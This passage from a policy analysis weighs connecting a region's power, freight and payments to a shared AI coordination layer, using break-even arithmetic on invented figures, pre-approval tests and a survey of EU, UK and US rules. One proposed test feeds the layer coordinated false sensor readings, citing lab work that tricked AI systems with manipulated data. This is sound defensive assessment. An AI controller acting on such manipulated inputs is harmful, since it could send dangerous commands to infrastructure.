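| Failures travel mainly from electricity to other services | Spain and Portugal; San Francisco | Supported |
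| Two networks that depend on each other can collapse suddenly | Superconducting networks | Supported in the laboratory; untested for infrastructure |
| Linear flow models capture the main ways a grid can fail | Spain and Portugal: the cascade ran on voltage, which these models leave out | Contradicted |
| Sites with similar rules can disconnect together | Spain; data centers in Northern Virginia | Supported |
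| Simultaneous requests can overload a shared hub | San Francisco, by Waymo's own account | Supported by one event |
| One shared defect can stop many separate organizations | The CrowdStrike and Amazon Web Services incidents | Supported |
| Automatic load shedding can save a grid that has lost its neighbors | Italy in 1993 and 2003 | Supported in 1993; contradicted in 2003 |
| A controller that sees several networks can stop a cascade | Italy: the means existed and nobody used them in time | Untested, but plausible within electricity |
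| A moderate amount of load sharing is safest | No event here compares different amounts | Untested |
| A shared AI layer makes cascades between infrastructures worse | Mechanisms only, in the survey by Thapa and colleagues | Untested |
| A shared AI layer stops cascades between infrastructures | Simulations of other kinds of controller | Untested |

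## Deciding whether to connect, and on what terms

A region has reason to connect if the cascades that coordination prevents would cost more than the failures the layer adds. In yearly terms, the condition is

fL > λC

*L* is what the region loses to cascades in an average year without the layer, and *f* is the share of that loss that coordination removes. λ is the number of layer failures per year, and *C* is the cost of one failure. The layer breaks even when λ = *fL*/*C*.

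### The break-even failure rate

Suppose power, freight and payments each lose 40 units a year to cascades, and coordination removes 30 percent of the total. The saving is 0.3 × 120, or 36 units a year. All the figures are invented, and a unit could be a million dollars. The failure rate that the region can tolerate then depends on what one failure costs:

| Kind of failure | Cost of one failure | Layer breaks even if it fails once in | Failure-free years needed as proof |
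|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, no local fallback | 600 | 17 years | 50 |
| Wrong commands | 1,800 | 50 years | 150 |
| Silence, with local fallback | 60 | 20 months | 5 |

The last column shows how long the layer would have to run without a failure before an assessor could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below break-even. At a rate of λ failures per year, the chance of no failure in *T* years is e^(−λT), which drops to 5 percent when *T* is about 3/λ. No region will wait 50 years, but five is feasible if the model doesn't change much in that time. So besides reducing the harm from each failure, local fallback lets the region check a supplier's reliability claim within the life of a contract.

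Ten regions that ran the same layer for five years would collect 50 years of experience between them. Those years would be weaker evidence than 50 independent years, because one defect could affect all ten regions on the same day.

A real layer can both go silent and send wrong commands, and the losses add up. If a layer with local fallback goes silent once in five years, the average loss from silence is 12 units a year. That leaves 24 units a year for losses from wrong commands. Each wrong command causes a loss of 1,800 units, so the region can tolerate only one every 75 years. If limits on commands reduced that loss to 300 units, the region could tolerate one every 12 or 13 years.

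The saving of 36 units a year also has to come from the layer itself. If a good list of critical sites and a telephone would remove 20 percent of the losses without any AI, the layer adds only 10 percentage points, or 12 units a year. If each failure loses 600 units, the layer breaks even at one failure every 50 years instead of one every 17. The layer's running costs also reduce the saving. And if the layer tends to be down in the same storms that start cascades, it will miss some of the cascades it was meant to stop.

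### Which number decides the result

To see which input matters most, take a layer that fails once in 25 years at a cost of 600. It loses 24 units a year and saves 36, so the region gains 12. The table changes one input at a time:

| Input | Range | Net yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cascade losses | 80 to 160 | 0 to +24 |
| Share removed by coordination | 10% to 40% | −12 to +24 |
| Cost of one failure | 60 to 1,800 | +34 to −36 |
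| Time between failures | 100 years to 5 years | +30 to −84 |

The ranges are invented, so the ranking is only as reliable as they are. But the failure rate should probably have the widest range, since the beta-factor estimates alone ran from one total failure in six years to one in 550 years.

The layer's benefit is also limited to the 120 units that the region now loses each year, while the losses from its failures have no such limit. Even if the layer prevented all of the current losses, a failure every five years that lost 600 units would cancel the savings.

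Averaging also counts a single loss of 1,800 the same as losing 36 a year for 50 years. Most regions would mind the single loss more, because hospitals and water systems can absorb small yearly shortages much more easily than one huge shortage. A cautious assessor might therefore require the layer to beat the break-even rate by a factor of two or three.

### Four tests before approval

Tests can measure much of the harm a failure would cause, but they provide little evidence of how often one will happen. The assessor can run each test on a simulator first, then at a few sites, then in one district with staff standing by.

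| Test | What it measures | Result that should block approval |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the layer under stress | Cost of silence | A site becomes unsafe, or customers lose more service than the calculation assumed |
| Feed it a false signal | Cost of wrong commands | The sites' combined response exceeds the grid's reserve |
| Send a faulty update to a small group first | How far a defect spreads | The update gets past the group, or the supplier can change the model without notice |
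| Restart without the layer | Length of an outage | Any step of the restart needs the layer |

Disconnecting sites from the layer is a useful test only when losing the layer would matter, such as during an evening peak with a large power station out of service. The staff on shift should not know the hour in advance. If 30 randomly chosen sites out of 1,000 all run safely on their own, then at 95 percent confidence, nearly 10 percent of the region's sites could still be unable to do so. Showing that fewer than 1 percent would fail takes about 300 sites. The larger sample is justified because fallback can fail widely. In Italy in 2003, only eight of 31 generating units fell back as designed.

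In the *false signal* test, the layer's commands should go to a simulator instead of real equipment. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) describes several studies in which Saman Zonouz's laboratory tricked AI systems with false or manipulated data. A set of false readings that agree with each other is a harder test than a single absurd reading.

The signals should also include emergencies unlike any in the training data, such as an overvoltage for a layer trained on shortages. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI designed for statistically representable risks has trouble with cascades and crises beyond its training assumptions. They favor "bounded autonomy" for AI in infrastructure. If the layer does badly on such signals, the assessor could still approve it for normal conditions and have it hand control to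 staff when readings leave the range it was trained on. The handover would then need testing too.

The *faulty update* can be a harmless change, such as shifting a schedule by ten minutes, as long as it is one that operators should notice. The supplier sends it to perhaps 2 percent of sites, and the assessor times how long operators take to find it and restore the old version. If a defect causes a loss of 600 when it reaches every site, stopping it at 2 percent of sites reduces the loss to about 12.

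Operators may not know that a model has been updated. The reliability standard CIP-010 requires North American utilities to keep a record of their systems' configuration. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, points out that a vendor can update a model and change how a tool behaves without altering anything in that record. The consultancy has services to sell, but the gap is plausible if the model runs on the vendor's computers. The contract should therefore treat every change to the model as a change to the system.

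The *restart* begins with everything off, including the layer's own data center. Staff bring back one part of the grid using local controls and written procedures they can read without the network. Then they reconnect the layer to its sites one group at a time, because a rush of requests can delay a repaired system's recovery, as happened at Amazon in 2025. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* likewise calls for stress tests of the infrastructure that AI runs on, to make sure that one component's failure doesn't spread through the system.

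A layer that passes all four tests could still fail often, but the region would be able to withstand the failures. The test results go out of date, however. Reed and colleagues describe "runtime behavioural drift", in which an AI agent's behavior shifts as its interactions accumulate. The assessor should repeat the tests after each major change of model, and at least once a year even if the supplier reports no change.

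### Rules and proposals in December 2026

The EU's AI Act treats some AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes this category as safety components whose failure could endanger people's lives and health. Point 2 of the act's Annex III covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It doesn't mention payments or rail freight, so it would apply to only some of the example region's infrastructure.

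The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of "performance optimisation", efficiency or convenience. A supplier might claim this exclusion for a layer that optimizes schedules, but a system still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The disconnection and false-signal tests would provide good evidence of whether it would. Local fallback might make losing the layer's signals harmless, but a layer that can send dangerous commands could still qualify as a safety component.

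The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private operator therefore has an incentive to connect before the deadline. It's unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change, so a region that connects early should write the duties into its contract instead of relying on the law.

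Technical standards are also late. A system that complies with official European standards is legally presumed to meet the act's requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published one standard, on quality management, while the rest were still in development.

The law also allows suppliers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them, under a testing plan, which gives European regions a legal route for trials like the four above. The supplier of a high-risk system must have a written agreement on information and technical access with the companies that supply its models and components. If someone adapts an existing AI system for a high-risk use, the original supplier must disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it clearly ruled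 out such a use. The assessor should check the original terms of use for that exclusion.

In finance, the oversight applies to suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, European financial supervisors can inspect technology companies they designate as critical to the sector. The UK Treasury can also designate critical suppliers, whose services to finance are then overseen by the Bank of England and the financial regulators. These powers could reach the cloud company behind the layer, but their purpose is to protect the financial system. They also don't settle who is responsible for an AI system's decisions. Reed and colleagues quote a 2026 review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that describes a potential gap between such decisions and regulators' ability to identify a responsible party.

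The standards NERC proposed in November treat AI as a customer of the grid, not its controller. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they would apply to computing loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. A coordination layer that runs from a 50-megawatt data center could fall under these rules because of the electricity it uses, but they would not cover the commands it sends.

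Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that existing rules do not adequately manage risks across the whole AI sector. It proposes designating the sector as critical infrastructure, with the federal cybersecurity agency CISA leading its protection, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). ARI also expects bureaucratic difficulties, because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, wants the ability to keep infrastructure running to become a central aim of American AI security policy. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which the coalition published in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration.

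*Load-Bearing*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on December 3, 2026, is the proposal closest to the subject of a shared layer. Pendleton and colleagues spent a year studying how AI and critical infrastructure affect each other. Their recommendations are for federal and state governments, businesses and other organizations. They compare the adoption of AI with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards in place before changing course becomes too difficult and expensive.

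They also contrast a bank, where a failed AI model might cause an unneeded fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where the power might go out. That comparison is fair while the two are separate, but in a region where the layer uses payments data to predict electricity demand, the bank's error could spread to the utility.

| Rule or proposal | Reach | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure entry | Several sectors, but not payments or rail freight | Duties apply from December 2, 2027 |
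| EU and UK oversight of critical suppliers | Finance only | In force |
| CIP-010 | Electricity only | In force |
| NERC's computing-load standards | Electricity only | With the federal regulator |
| New York's AI inventory | Electricity, gas and water | Ordered in September 2026 |
| Critical infrastructure status for AI | The AI sector and its links to others | Proposal |
| *Load-Bearing* | AI across critical infrastructure | Recommendations |

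### Who judges the combined risk

No rule in force makes one body responsible for deciding whether a particular layer makes power, freight and payments safer as a whole. The amended AI Act gives the EU's AI Office exclusive power over some systems whose supplier also built the underlying model, but it leaves those listed under critical infrastructure to national authorities, so a layer that crosses a border could face several of these authorities. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive also requires EU countries to assess how sectors depend on each other, but the result is a national risk assessment, not approval of a specific system. New York's utility commission comes fairly close to having this responsibility for electricity, gas and water, but its order requires only an inventory.

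When regulators decide separately, the result can be bad for the region. Suppose that of the 36 units saved each year, 28 go to the power company, six to freight and two to the banks. The layer fails once in 15 years, and a failure costs each of them 200 units, or about 13 a year. The power company then gains about 15 units a year, while the region as a whole loses four. An electricity regulator that looked only at its own sector would approve the layer. A regulator could also block a layer that would help everyone else.

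Until a law assigns the job, the region's regulators would have to create a joint body themselves, with access to all three companies' data and the power to refuse the connection. Reed and colleagues say that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective when an AI system acts on its own, which is another reason to decide before connecting. They also point out that no company in an AI supply chain has a complete picture of the system, so the joint body can't leave the decision to the supplier.

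### Connecting now

The region already loses 120 units a year, and each year of delay forgoes a saving of 36. Waiting three years would forgo 108, nearly as much as the region would lose in two failures of a layer with local fallback. Grid operators also have practical reasons to want AI tools. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) argues that these tools can give operators real-time recommendations and let them make faster, better-informed decisions at critical moments.

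If a region refuses a shared layer, its power company, railway and banks will still each buy AI tools, perhaps built on the same model, and nobody will test how those tools behave together. A formal proposal makes the dependence on shared AI visible while the region can still set conditions. The region's staff still know how to run everything by hand, so they can write the fallback procedures and judge whether those procedures work. Pendleton and colleagues think AI has enough momentum now to bear the cost of added resilience, but they expect the opportunity to be brief.

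Security may be another reason to connect. The OT Cyber Coalition warns that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defenses can respond. A Georgia Tech project combines AI with detailed knowledge of power systems to detect attacks in near real time. A layer that monitors several networks might detect a coordinated attack that looks like unrelated faults from each control room, though this is an inference.

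### Waiting

A region can wait to connect and still benefit later, but once connected it may be unable to disconnect. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labor gradually, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse the change. Ten years after the last manual shift, a fallback that depends on staff may still be in the written plans but no longer be usable.

The saving is also least certain in the emergencies that matter most. No study has measured a 30 percent reduction from an AI layer across sectors, and the strongest simulations cover one grid with a non-AI controller. A shared list of critical sites, or a planning model like Britain's, could provide part of the benefit with much less dependence. By 2028 there should be more technical standards, and the EU's duties will apply. Other regions may also have made mistakes that later adopters can learn from.

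### When the region can still disconnect

The two cases can be compared with one more invented example. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the layer fails once in 100 years and a 20 percent chance that it fails once in five, at 600 per failure. A reliable layer gains 30 units a year and an unreliable one loses 84. Suppose also that the region finds out which it has after three years, whether or not it connects. Over 20 years, the expected gains are:

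| Choice | Expected gain over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Connect now, with no way back | 144 |
| Wait three years, then connect only if the layer is reliable | 408 |
| Connect now, and disconnect after three years if it is unreliable | 430 |

Waiting is far better than an irreversible connection, but slightly worse than one the region can undo. The decision depends mainly on whether the region could disconnect in practice.

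The example overstates how much the region would learn, though. Even a layer that fails once in five years has a 55 percent chance of running for its first three years without a failure. If the region disconnects only after seeing a failure, the last figure falls from 430 to about 273. Waiting has the same weakness if the other regions' experience is just as uninformative, and if every region waits, nobody learns how the layer performs in service.

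These numbers support different decisions for different functions. The region can reasonably connect a function now, and check the failure rate as it goes, if local fallback and limits keep the loss from a failure near 60, as they might for advice, shared readings or small shifts in demand. It should wait to connect any function whose failure would mean a loss of 600 or 1,800, because it can't show in advance that such failures are rare enough.

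For the functions it approves, the region needs terms that keep disconnection possible. Approval could lapse after two years unless the layer passes the tests again. The contract could also require the supplier to announce each change of model and to pay a stated share of the damage when the layer fails. Each infrastructure could run without the layer for a full day once a year, at a busy time its operators choose, with its regular staff at the controls.
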